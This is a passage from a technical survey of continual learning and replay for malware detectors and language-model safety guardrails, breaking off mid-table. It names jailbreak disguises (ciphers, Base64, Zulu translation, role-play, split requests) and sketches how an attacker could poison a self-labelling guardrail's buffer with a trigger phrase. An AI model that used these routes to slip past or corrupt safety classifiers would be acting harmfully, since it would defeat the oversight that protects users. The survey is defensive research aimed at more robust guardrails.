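Rahman and colleagues excluded rare families from the test. They dropped every Windows family with fewer than 400 files, which left 100 of about 2,900. For Android, they used 100 families with at least 200 apps each. They report average accuracy but no scores for individual families, so the results do not show whether equal shares helped the smallest families included.

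### When the detector only separates malware from harmless files

Equal shares no longer had an advantage when the network had only two labels, malware and benign. On a year of Windows files, split into monthly updates, plain fine-tuning scored 93.1% and full retraining 96.4%. With 200,000 old files per update, proportional MADAR scored 96.0%, random choice 95.9% and equal shares 95.5%. On nine years of Android apps, the standard version of MADAR with equal shares reached at most 96.3%, while random choice reached 97.2%. A variant of MADAR that looks for outliers in the network's internal features reached 97.1% with equal shares.

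Rahman and colleagues explain that the data contain many small families, which use up the budget under equal shares but add little to the coverage of malware as a whole. This is a good reason to prefer proportional shares if every file counts equally. However, average accuracy does not measure what matters to an operator worried about a rare attack.

The equal-share version of MADAR is also at a disadvantage because, with many small families, it trains on fewer old files than its budget allows. When a family has fewer files than its share, MADAR takes them all but does not give the unused places to other families. For example, if the budget allows 100,000 malware files and there are 2,900 families, each family's share is about 34, so a family with five files leaves 29 places empty. CBRS would fill those places from larger classes, so the comparison may understate how well a full balanced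 buffer would perform.

The comparisons with earlier replay methods are less reliable than those with random replay. On Windows files, the paper's version of standard experience replay fell to about 70% with large budgets, well below fine-tuning with no replay. On Android apps, it scored less than 50%, while a detector that accepted every app would score about 89%, the share of apps that are harmless. Random replay scored above 95% on both datasets with larger budgets, so the poor results probably reflect how the researchers implemented or tuned the standard method.

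### Generating old malware instead of storing it

An operator who cannot keep old files could train a model to imitate them. *MalCL* (Park, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator that produces artificial examples competes against a discriminator trained to tell them from real ones. Each artificial example is a list of numbers that resembles a description of a malware file, not a working program. *MalCL* then keeps the examples whose internal features are closest to the average for each malware family.

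Park and colleagues tested MalCL on the same 100 Windows families, again starting with 50 and adding five at a time. It averaged 54.5% accuracy, compared with 27.5% without replay and 88.7% for joint training. Two earlier generative methods designed for images scored about 27%, no better than training without replay.

The results depended on choosing artificial examples separately for each family. An alternative rule that compared them with the average of each batch, regardless of family, selected examples from only a few families and scored 50.3%. A generator can thus lose rare categories much as a random buffer does, by producing convincing examples of only some categories.

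Real examples worked better than generated ones. On the same families, the MADAR experiments reached 51.9% with just 100 randomly chosen real files per update and 70.3% with 500. The gap is large, though the comparison is approximate because the classifiers differed. Generated replay of this kind makes sense mainly when an operator has to delete the originals, and even a few hundred real files it may lawfully keep could be more useful.

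MalCL reached an average accuracy of 74% when it was trained on the 50 largest families first, compared with 52% for the same version when families came in random order. Park and colleagues suggest that training order can reduce forgetting. However, the first 50 families averaged 5,397 files each and the later ones only 670, so each later update added relatively little new data. If the test set has similar proportions, about 89% of it belongs to the large families, and accuracy would mostly measure how well the network remembered those. Operators also cannot choose the order in which attackers release malware.

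This test also leaves out the smallest families because it uses the same cutoff of 400 files. Park and colleagues report the mean and minimum accuracy across updates but do not score small families separately. MalCL performed worse on the Windows data than on Android apps, which they attribute to the more uneven family sizes in the Windows data.

### Few labels and changing malware

Most of these experiments assume that every training example has a correct label. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic setup, with labels for only 20% of the files in an initial period. After that, analysts label a fixed number each month, usually 100. The paper cites an estimate that one analyst can review about 80 files a day.

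For each unlabelled file, SEED looks for a similar labelled file and trains the network to make similar predictions for both. It also limits updates to directions that interfere less with what the network has learned about earlier malware. The replay buffer keeps all labelled examples and adjusts how many benign and malicious files it draws for training.

SEED sends analysts files that are close to its stored examples, half of them near the benign group and half near the malware group. It avoids the files least like the stored examples because most of those turned out to be benign, and training on them biased the detector. As a result, a new attack that resembles neither group might never reach an analyst.

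Amalapuram and colleagues compared SEED with several methods, including CBRS, that had labels for all the training data. The table shows how well three methods detected malware in the initial period and in the later months. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over time. A-GEM uses stored examples to block updates that would increase the average loss on those examples.

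| Dataset | Period | CBRS | A-GEM | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS (Windows, 12 months) | Initial | 0.621 | 0.527 | 0.701 |
| | Later | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.810 |
| AndroZoo (Android, 3 years) | Initial | 0.925 | 0.901 | 0.878 |
| | Later | 0.781 | 0.938 | 0.855 |
| APIGraph (Android, 7 years) | Initial | 0.923 | 0.939 | 0.953 |
| | Later | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.930 |

SEED did best on the Windows files despite having far fewer labels. On the Android datasets, A-GEM was better in the later months, so labelling everything still clearly helped there.

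On AndroZoo, CBRS had the highest score of any method in the initial period but did much worse than A-GEM in the later months. This could mean that the buffer preserved old knowledge but made it harder to learn new patterns, but Amalapuram and colleagues do not explain the drop. They also did not test the same method with an unbalanced buffer, which would show whether balancing caused it. With only two labels, CBRS also cannot keep a large malware family from displacing a small one in the buffer.

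### How wrong labels spread through replay

SEED also provides evidence on how much label errors matter. Antivirus programs can change their verdicts on a new file for weeks or months after it appears, so the buffer may store early mistakes. Amalapuram and colleagues simulated these mistakes by flipping some of the labels. The table shows malware scores in the later months, with 20% of the initial data labelled.

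| Labels flipped | BODMAS | AndroZoo | APIGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 10% | 0.807 | 0.857 | 0.848 |
| 40% | 0.792 | 0.590 | 0.455 |
| 80% | 0.467 | 0.116 | 0.087 |
| 80%, corrected a month later | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.877 |

An error rate of 10% did almost no harm on two datasets but clearly lowered the score on the third. To reduce the damage, Amalapuram and colleagues propose waiting one, three or eleven months before adding new examples to the buffer, so that their labels have time to stabilize. In the simulation, every label was correct after the wait, so the last row shows how much correct labels help but not that waiting will produce them.

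Delaying the entry of new examples into the buffer does little harm for common attacks, because more examples keep arriving. A rare attack might produce only five examples before it disappears, and the detector could start to forget the attack before those examples enter the buffer. For rare categories, asking an analyst to check the labels immediately would be safer than waiting.

All these scores treat malware as one category. They show that a detector can adapt to changing malware with few labels, but a detector can still score high after it has forgotten a small malware family. The tests of the extended balancing rule and of SSF, the intrusion detector that deliberately drops old traffic, have the same limitation.

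### What carries over to text classifiers

The malware results suggest that fixed labels reduce average forgetting. On EMBER, the gap between plain fine-tuning and full retraining was 60 points when the network had to name families and about three when it only had to separate malware from benign files. The two tests used different selections of files and different kinds of update, so the labels are not the only difference. Still, a guardrail with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" is much closer to the second case, so its operator should not expect the near-total collapse that Ariffin and colleagues saw in their first scenario.

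A classifier's average performance can drop only slightly even when it completely forgets a rare attack, and none of these experiments measured how often that happens. Rahman and colleagues counted forgotten files month by month, but only for benign programs, the largest malware families, and malware without a family label.

Guardrails are also built on pre-trained language models, while the intrusion and malware detectors learned from tables of numbers without that broad pre-training. The earlier probe experiments found that pre-trained language models can keep useful features even when their last layer stops using them. This is a reason to expect that forgetting will do less damage in a guardrail, and perhaps be easier to repair, but pre-training does not remove the last layer's bias towards recent classes.

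Buffer sizes are harder to transfer. In the intrusion data, most attack classes are each named after a single tool, and joint training separates all the classes almost perfectly, so a few dozen flows can represent an attack. Malware families vary more, and replaying 5,000 files still left the best version of MADAR 2.4 points below full retraining. Prompts may vary even more, since an attacker can make the same request in many styles and languages. An operator would need to test how many examples each attack category requires rather than copy a figure such as 1%.

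The equal-share result for malware families is most relevant to classifiers that name the type of attack. In the malware test closest to a two-label guardrail, proportional shares did slightly better, but that test measured average accuracy. Neither result directly shows whether equal shares would protect a rare kind of jailbreak that is labelled only "unsafe".

MADAR's selection of varied examples should be easier to apply to text. One variant uses 128 values from a hidden layer instead of the original file features, and a guardrail computes similar values for every prompt. With 20,000 old Windows files and equal shares, this variant scored 86.2%, compared with 85.8% for the standard version. As with other methods that favour unusual examples, an analyst would have to check the outliers for wrong labels.

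Text has a clear advantage over malware features because people can read it. An analyst can check whether an old prompt still violates the current policy, reword it, or write a new one that uses the same trick. Analysts cannot check MalCL's artificial feature lists this way. MalCL's modest accuracy is therefore weak evidence against using a language model to write replacement prompts, which is a different method with different errors.

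A text buffer can also be corrupted. Ariffin and colleagues assumed that the attacker could change stored examples directly, but anyone who sends prompts to a guardrail can put text into its logs, though they normally can't choose the label. If the guardrail labels its own training data, an attacker could take harmful prompts that it already misses and send many of them with an unusual phrase included. Some could enter the buffer labeled "safe", and replaying them might train the guardrail to treat the phrase as a sign that a prompt is safe. None of these experiments tested this attack, but it is a reason to have analysts check prompts that share an unusual pattern before adding them to the buffer.

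## Results from guardrails for language models

Guardrails can learn to catch a new attack from a handful of examples. Few experiments retest earlier attacks after later updates, so there is much less evidence on whether guardrails still catch them. In the clearest case where developers retested earlier attacks, the guardrail forgot very little. The developers had retrained it on all the data they had kept, without a limited buffer or time decay.

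### Learning ten new attacks

Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. They trained it to label plain-language prompts using 6,905 safe examples and 12,233 unsafe ones. They also used a second training objective to teach it to distinguish such prompts from about 17,000 jailbreaks, which were provided without safety labels.

In use, the guardrail measures how far a prompt's internal features are from those of the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt. If the distance to the nearer average is greater than it was for 99% of the training prompts, the guardrail treats the prompt as unfamiliar and trains on it. The update changes only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and replays no older examples.

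The test covered ten attack types: three that use a persona or a fictional scene, three that use ciphers or encodings, translation into Zulu, requests split into pieces, requests inside program code, and instructions that discourage refusal. Each type had about 50 prompts for updates and 50 for testing. When trained on one prompt at a time, AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after 2 to 38 prompts, with a median of 2. Llama Guard, updated the same way, needed a median of 4. Both learned to detect Base64 and Zulu attacks more slowly than the others.

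These speeds are less surprising than they seem because each attack's prompts all use the same method of disguise. Every update prompt was also unsafe, so the guardrail could have improved either by learning to recognise the disguise or by becoming more likely to label any strange text unsafe. The test included no harmless prompts in the same disguises, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

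An operator would also need to check labels before each update. The detector's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts as unfamiliar. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, fewer than 3% of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks. The experiment avoided this problem by training only on prompts known to be attacks.

### What an F1 of 80% can hide

After the updates, Yang and colleagues tested the guardrail on 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts in ordinary language. They compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The last row of the table gives calculated results for a guardrail that labels every prompt unsafe.

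| Method | Attacks detected, median | F1 on ordinary prompts, median | F1, range over ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters | 100% | 85.2% | 84.8–85.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0–80.1% |
| Everything labelled unsafe | 100% | 80.3% | – |

Yang and colleagues conclude that adapters preserve more of what the guardrail had learned than full fine-tuning does. However, full fine-tuning may have caused a collapse worse than ordinary forgetting, in which the guardrail calls almost every prompt unsafe. After every attack, the fully fine-tuned guardrail had an F1 of almost exactly 0.800, and it detected 100% of the disguised prompts. A guardrail that called everything unsafe would catch all 640 unsafe prompts and raise 314 false alarms, for an F1 of 2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 0.803. If it missed four unsafe prompts and still blocked every safe one, its F1 would be 0.800.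 Training on only unsafe examples could easily produce such a collapse.

This reading assumes that "unsafe" is the positive class, which Yang and colleagues do not specify. If they averaged F1 over both labels, a guardrail that labeled everything unsafe would score only about 0.40, so full fine-tuning could not have collapsed in this way.

On the same assumption, an F1 of 85% is not high either. A guardrail with that score would block 57% of safe prompts if it caught 95% of unsafe ones, or 30% if it caught 85%. The score changed by at most 0.4 points during the updates, so the adapters did little further harm, but the guardrail may have raised many false alarms from the start.

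*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text a language model will read. On inputs from unfamiliar fields, one detector lost most of its recall on program code. Another kept its recall on code but flagged more harmless legal text. Neither failure was visible in a single F1 score. A third detector flagged about 92% of harmless inputs that opened with wording like an official instruction. Reporting missed attacks and false alarms separately would also show whether AdaptiveGuard collapsed under full fine-tuning.

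### Whether earlier attacks were retested

In the main tests, the guardrail started from the same weights before each attack. These tests can show damage to its handling of ordinary prompts, but not whether learning to detect a cipher attack makes it forget how to detect a role-play attack.

Yang and colleagues also updated a single guardrail on all ten attacks in sequence, without resetting it between attacks. It detected 100% of attacks when they trained it on every update prompt. When they stopped training on each attack once detection reached 95%, it detected 98% on average, with 86% for Base64 and 92% for Zulu.

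They take this as evidence that the guardrail remembered earlier attacks. But they describe testing it after each update on the attack it had just learned, which measures learning. Measuring forgetting would require testing the final version on all ten attacks, and they report no such test.

They also do not report F1 on ordinary prompts for this sequence. By the end, the guardrail had trained on nearly 500 unsafe prompts in a row, and it would still have scored 100% if it had begun to label everything unsafe. Retesting the final version on the ten existing sets, with harmless prompts added in each disguise, would be an easy way to check for this.

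### Retraining on every earlier threat

Sangfor's guardrail provides better evidence on retention, because Ming and colleagues retested earlier threats after every round. The table gives F1 for the five threats that had at least one later round. Each test set includes both harmful and harmless prompts, so a guardrail that blocked everything would score poorly.

| Threat | When first learned | Lowest score afterwards | After the last round |
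|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 96.7 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

Scores fell by no more than 1.5 points on any threat. The final version scored higher than the original on five of six public safety benchmarks and 0.2 points lower on the sixth. This is good evidence that a guardrail can keep learning for several rounds without forgetting, at least when developers train each version from the base model on all retained data. The experiment had no version trained without the old data, so it cannot show how much forgetting the old data prevented.

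Scores can also change without any forgetting. On a separate set of classical Chinese attacks, F1 went from 91.7 to 97.3 and then to 94.6 across three successive versions, although the relevant training data stayed in place. Sangfor's release rule allows a drop of up to 5 points on an earlier threat, which is not much larger than this variation.

Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard on the same threats. It scored 93.6 on classical Chinese and 94.5 on role-play, but only 18.8 on false territorial claims and 70.1 on dangerous misinformation. Its detector never flagged the prompts for the last two threats because they look ordinary, so the guardrail never trained on them. For the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the prompts, and Ming and colleagues supplied the rest of the training batch to give AdaptiveGuard the best chance. A replay buffer filled by such a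 detector would contain few or no examples of attacks that are new only in content.

### Balancing by the guardrail's own errors

Sangfor's pipeline balances its training data by label and difficulty rather than by attack category. The deployed guardrail classifies each new example eight times. The pipeline keeps every "hard" example, which is one that the guardrail gets wrong at least once or classifies with an average confidence of 80% or less.

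The rule then adds up to half as many easy examples as hard ones for the label the guardrail already handles better, and up to a quarter as many for the other label. This offsets the guardrail's tendency to block too much or too little. Ming and colleagues compared this rule with three alternatives on two threats.

| Examples kept | Gambling: recall | False alarms | F1 | Role-play: recall | False alarms | F1 |
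|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 96.9 | 2.0 | 97.3 | 97.6 | 1.4 | 98.5 |
| Hard only | 89.9 | 8.8 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 3.1 | 89.4 |
| Easy shares reversed | 96.6 | 8.0 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 1.4 | 97.3 |
| Sangfor's rule | 98.9 | 1.5 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 1.7 | 98.4 |

The rule roughly matched the full batch with 2,740 examples for gambling and 2,235 for role-play. Dropping all the easy examples lowered performance by 8 to 9 points compared with the rule. This fits the earlier finding by Piet and colleagues that retraining only on the least certain half of the data lowered detection. Both results are evidence against filling a guardrail's buffer with only hard cases.

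The comparison uses examples of only one new threat at a time. Old and new attack categories never compete for space, so the comparison does not show whether a rare category would benefit from an equal share of that space.

When a new version does not perform well enough, the pipeline can add a stage of reinforcement learning on all the accumulated data, with a heavier penalty for missed attacks than for false alarms. In the role-play round, this stage raised F1 on role-play attacks from 93.5 to 98.4 and on all four earlier threats by 1.4 to 2.7 points. However, F1 fell from 73.2 to 68.7 on requests disguised in mathematical symbols, which the guardrail had not yet trained on. More training on known attacks can therefore make a guardrail slightly worse at catching an unknown one.

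### Fine-tuning on harmless instructions

Updates that contain no safety labels can do much more damage, as in the study described earlier, where Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three guardrails on general instructions. They measured the damage by giving each guardrail 20 harmful prompts and searching the replies for refusal wording.

| Guardrail | Refusals before | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the remedy |
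|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| WildGuard | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Granite Guardian's collapse is far too large to be due to chance, and it matches the loss of separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the model's internal features. In WildGuard, the distance between the average harmful and average harmless prompts fell from 11.0 to 7.9, but the prompts within each group also moved closer together, so the groups stayed about as distinct as before.

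The test searches for refusals, so it can miss a correct response from a guardrail, which normally returns a verdict such as "unsafe". Before any fine-tuning, 18 of Llama Guard's 20 replies counted as neither refusing nor complying. Some of the change in the other models may also come from losing their usual output format, since the new data taught them to answer instructions.

The remedy, Fisher-weighted safety subspace regularization, works in three steps:

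1. Before fine-tuning, pass 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts through the original guardrail, and find the 32 directions in its features that best capture the difference between the two groups and the variation within them.
2. During fine-tuning, penalise changes along those directions, with heavier penalties where the features are more active.
3. Strengthen the penalty when the new task and the safety objective pull the weights in opposite directions.

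This resembles replay because the model processes a small store of old prompts throughout training, but it is trained to reproduce its original features for those prompts instead of their labels.

On a larger set of harmful prompts, WildGuard's attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after plain fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the remedy. Llama Guard 3 judged the outputs, so the rate seems to measure how often WildGuard wrote harmful text rather than how often it failed to flag harmful prompts.

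Hossain and colleagues also break these results down by type of harm, which few studies of updated guardrails do. After plain fine-tuning, the attack success rate rose in 11 of 22 categories, fell in two, and stayed the same in nine. For malware and hacking it rose from 10% to 40%, while for fraud it fell from 10% to zero.

With the remedy, attack success for physical harm rose from zero to 10%, which the researchers attribute to a lack of physical-harm prompts among the 80. The percentages suggest that each category had only 10 or 16 test prompts, so the rise probably comes from a single prompt. The explanation is still plausible, and it would also apply to a replay buffer, since stored prompts protect a category best when they include examples of it.

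### How developers refresh guardrails in practice

OpenAI's 2022 moderation system is an early published example of updating a classifier for rare categories. When Markov and colleagues tested ways to select examples for labelling, they trained a new model in each cycle on a growing dataset. To choose which items annotators would label, they also weighted groups of sampled items by the square root of group size, the same compromise as setting ρ to 0.5 in partitioning reservoir sampling. They did not measure the effect of this weighting separately.

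For the rarest categories, researchers showed a language model some existing examples, had it write more, and sent the results to annotators. This noticeably improved the classifier's performance, but adding a much larger set of generated text without checking each label made the classifier worse.

Their results also show that adding data for one purpose can harm performance on another category. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples, with all the old examples kept in the training set, raised the score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 but lowered the score for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. (The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three runs.) Adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic then raised the graphic violence score to 0.443.

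Piet and colleagues tested how often a jailbreak detector needs retraining. When the detector started with a month of human-labelled data, retraining it monthly on its own labels worked as well as retraining it weekly. When it started with only a week of such data, retraining every two months was no better than never retraining. They warn that training on all the data gathered so far could become too expensive over several years, and they leave finding a cheaper method to future work.

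Even after retraining, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of successful jailbreaks from two automated methods whose attacks were unlike those it had seen. A separate monitor replaces the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with ten known harmful requests and checks whether a language model complies. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same jailbreaks, so it could supply a replay buffer with attacks that the detector misses.

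Some developers leave the classifier's weights unchanged. *LiSA* (2026) keeps the guardrail fixed and turns occasional user reports into reusable guidance, on the grounds that failures are sparse and repeated training is often impractical. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) adds missed attacks to knowledge bases, and its average detection rate reached 80% after 90 adversarial prompts. With the weights fixed, training cannot make the classifier forget an old attack, but a new rule can still conflict with an old one, so developers need to retest.

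*Persona Guardrail* describes a testing procedure that keeps near-copies and variants from one attack campaign in the same pool, so that prompts used to propose a policy change do not reappear in the test of that change. The procedure also limits how many examples any one source can contribute. The component that proposes a change cannot alter labels or approve its own proposal.

### Which parts of balanced, decayed replay remain untested

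None of these studies trains a guardrail from a fixed-size replay buffer. *COPA* (Sood, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) uses a small buffer divided by attack variant, but to train the language model itself to resist prompt injection. For guardrails, Sangfor's results support keeping old data and balancing the two labels within a new batch. No published guardrail study appears to have tested either time decay or equal buffer space for each attack category.

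The dataset from Piet and colleagues could support such a test because its prompts have dates and most of its jailbreaks come from known templates. A researcher could sort the templates into attack categories and use them to run the buffer comparison described earlier. The buffers would have to be small, because a detector retrained on all the data already catches 99.7% of jailbreaks, leaving little room for improvement. The results would apply only to single-message jailbreaks written by people, since the dataset was designed to cover only those.

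## Retraining, limited updates and other alternatives to replay

A small replay buffer saves little money because storage is cheap. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) puts the price of Google's cloud storage at about 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Storing one large image benchmark cost at most 6 cents, while a single training run on it cost about $100. *Continual Learning* (2023) argues that the usual reasons for storing few examples, cost and privacy, often do not apply in practice. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) favours keeping all the data and limiting only the computation. An operator could instead keep every labelled prompt and regularly retrain the classifier from scratch, sampling rare attacks more often.

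### The cost of retraining on everything

Ming and colleagues report that training their 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail takes about six hours on eight GPUs. The original version had about 200,000 training records, and each new threat adds roughly 2,500. The table uses these Sangfor figures to give a rough estimate of the cost of weekly updates for a year, assuming that training time grows in proportion to the data and that eight GPUs cost $30 an hour. That price is close to the one Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) cite for an older type of GPU in *Forget Forgetting*.

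| Method | Examples per update | Training time per update | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 202,500, rising to 330,000 | 6.1 hours, rising to 9.9 | $12,460 |
| New data and an equal amount of replay | 5,000 | 9 minutes | $234 |

Storing all 330,000 records, at 4 kilobytes each, would cost less than 3 cents a month, so replay saves almost nothing in storage. It saves about $12,000 a year in computing, a modest sum for a company that also pays analysts to confirm threats and check labels. Full retraining would cost nearly $60,000 for a guardrail with 8 billion parameters.

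The gap widens with each update because full retraining processes all the earlier examples again. If an operator starts with no data and adds n examples per update, T rounds of full retraining process nT(T + 1)/2 examples, while equal replay processes 2nT. Full retraining therefore takes about 13 times as much computation over 52 updates and 26 times as much over 104.

Replay also shortens the response to a new attack, but by a smaller proportion than it shortens training. In Sangfor's 16-hour round, people take two hours to confirm the threat, and language models take about five hours to write examples and three to check them. Cutting training to nine minutes would still leave about ten hours of other work. An operator in a hurry could release a replay update first and replace it later with a fully retrained version.

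Full retraining also prevents errors in one version's weights from carrying over to the next. An operator who updates incrementally can restore an earlier version, but a flaw that goes unnoticed for several updates stays in the starting weights for later versions.

### Replaying from a full archive

An operator can store all of its data and train on only part of it. Prabhu and colleagues tested this with a network already trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of image. They added another 1,000 kinds over 20 steps and kept all 2.4 million images in storage. Each step allowed 400 training iterations, enough to process a quarter to a half of the stored data. Methods that needed extra computation got fewer iterations.

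Under these limits, simple sampling from the archive matched or beat every more elaborate method. Sampling classes equally raised average accuracy by 2.5 points over random sampling in one test and made little difference in the others. Choosing varied images by clustering did worse because the clustering used half the budget. Training only on the newest images made the network forget the old classes completely.

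Security classifiers can also be trained on far less data. On Android apps, Rahman and colleagues came within 0.4 points of full retraining's average accuracy using 50,000 training examples instead of 680,000. That average does not show how accuracy changed on rare malware. In *MIITA* (2026), replay methods for language models also did poorly with very little storage and improved substantially with more.

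In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared replay with periodic retraining on 114 months of web pages. They updated a 3-billion-parameter language model every month and measured how well it predicted text from older months and from the current one. The table gives the error relative to that of a model trained on all months together; lower is better. "Falling learning rate" means that the maximum training step size shrinks each month.

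| Method | Training text, billion tokens | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half replay | 440 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half replay, falling learning rate | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Retraining about every two years | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Replay with a falling learning rate performed as well on old text as retraining did, with 2.6 times less computation. It also did better on current text, because the retrained model was often many months out of date. Giving every month an equal share of the training worked less well on current text, because each new month received a smaller share than the last. Replay worsened predictions about PyTorch, a fast-changing software library, but improved them for NumPy, an older one. Developers with a full archive therefore still need to decide how quickly to phase out each kind of data.

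### When part of the archive is missing

Retention limits can require deleting much of an archive. Cho and colleagues varied the share of old images available and compared retraining from scratch with continuing to train the existing weights using replay. The table gives average accuracy in percent on 100 classes learned in ten stages.

| Old images stored | Retraining from scratch | Replay |
|---|---|---|
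| 4% | 46.2 | 48.6 |
| 20% | 64.7 | 66.1 |
| 40% | 70.0 | 71.6 |
| 60% | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| 80% | 78.9 | 75.7 |

Retraining outperformed continuing from the existing weights only when most of the old data remained. With less data, the existing weights retained information that the model could no longer learn from the stored images. The amount of old data needed for retraining to do better could differ for prompts, but an operator who has deleted every original example of a rare attack has a good reason to continue from the old weights. If a deletion request also requires removing the data's influence on the model, this retention becomes a drawback, and retraining from a model that never saw the data is safer.

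### Penalties and distillation

Some methods try to prevent forgetting without any old examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which barely improved on plain fine-tuning in the main intrusion experiment, adds a penalty for weight changes to the loss:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i^old)²,

where θ_i is a weight, θ_i^old is its value before the update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how strongly the weight affects predictions on old data, based on squared gradients.

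Because F_i is an average over old data, this penalty does little to preserve detection of rare attacks. If 50 of 100,000 old prompts are encoded, they are only 0.05% of the examples averaged. A weight that matters only for encoded prompts therefore gets a low F_i, and training can change it with little penalty. An operator could instead average within each category and then across categories. This would require examples only while computing F_i.

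Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* that the estimates of importance can also become unreliable as the network changes. In the monthly web experiment, EWC only reduced the error on older text from 0.082 to 0.055.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. It compares the old and updated models only on new data, so they can give the same outputs on every new prompt and still respond differently to encoded text absent from the new data. LwF did not change the error on older web text.

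Distillation can also use stored examples, but it takes extra computation. Prabhu and colleagues found that, with equal computing budgets, adding distillation to replay lowered average accuracy on timestamped photographs of landmarks from 35.7% to 26.4%. The gap in final accuracy shrank from 11.4 points to 3.9 when they allowed ten times as many iterations.

### Dark experience replay

Dark experience replay (DER) stores the model's logits for each example instead of its label and penalises later changes to them. Buzzega and colleagues define the loss as

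L = L_new + α‖z − h(x)‖²,

where x is a stored example, z is its stored logits, and h(x) is the current model's logits. A variant called DER++ also stores the label and adds the usual loss on it.

Suppose a guardrail gives an encoded prompt logits of 1 for benign, 0 for role-play and 4 for encoded. An update then raises the benign logit to 3. The guardrail still chooses the right category, but the probability it assigns to that category has fallen from 0.94 to 0.72. With ordinary replay, the gradient on the benign logit is about 0.27. With DER and α = 0.5, it is 2, so training counteracts the change much more strongly before the prompt is misclassified.

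The stored logits also preserve the old model's mistakes. The label term in DER++ can correct some of them, but after a policy change an operator would have to replace both the labels and the logits. Buzzega and colleagues filled the buffer by reservoir sampling, but the same loss would work with a class-balanced buffer.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested DER on a related problem. They trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, sentiment analysis or code. The replay store held 250 to 500 examples, 5% of the size of the new dataset. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered, averaged over three test sets. The last column shows the results when 10% of the new training data was harmful.

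| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code | Mathematics, harmful data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | – |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | – |

Refresh learning replays stored examples but makes the model partly unlearn before each training step. MagMax merges two sets of weights after training, keeping for each weight the larger of the changes from safety training and the new task. This merge could easily remove the model's ability to detect a rare attack if the model learned it through small weight changes.

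Alssum and colleagues rate DER best overall. On clean data, all three methods that store examples did about equally well at preventing harmful answers. But refresh learning lowered sentiment accuracy from 95.4% to 87.3%, and A-GEM was much weaker when the new data contained harmful examples. DER lowered the mathematics score from 24.8% to 22.0%. Cutting DER's store from 250 examples to 50 raised the share of harmful requests the model answered only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

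Comparing DER with the SafeInstr baseline, which mixes safety examples into the new data much as ordinary replay does, gives some idea of what storing logits adds. With harmful data present, the model answered 5.8%, 6.4% and 7.2% of harmful requests after the three tasks under SafeInstr, compared with 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7% under DER.

LwF's apparent resistance to harmful data is doubtful. The paper reports identical rates on clean and contaminated data for all three tasks, which may be a copying error. When 20% of the data was harmful, the rate rose to 55.6% under LwF, compared with 3.5% under DER.

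DER also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. After mathematics training with harmful data, the model refused 14.4% of them under DER, 3.0% under LwF and 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. This may be partly because the buffer, as described, held only harmful prompts paired with refusals. The result is another reason to keep harmless requests that look harmful in a guardrail's buffer.

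These results come from a model that writes answers, not from a classifier. Fifty examples may represent refusal well because it is one broad behaviour, but a classifier may have to recognise dozens of different attacks. The scores also average over all harmful requests, so they could barely change even if the model stopped refusing a rare type.

### Gentler training and weight averaging

Overly aggressive training may cause much of the damage that replay repairs. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on Dolly and Alpaca, two datasets of ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model answered afterwards and its score out of 10 for following instructions.

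| Method | Uses safety examples | Harmful answers, Dolly | Harmful answers, Alpaca | Instruction score, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 16.0 | 18.5 | 4.46 |
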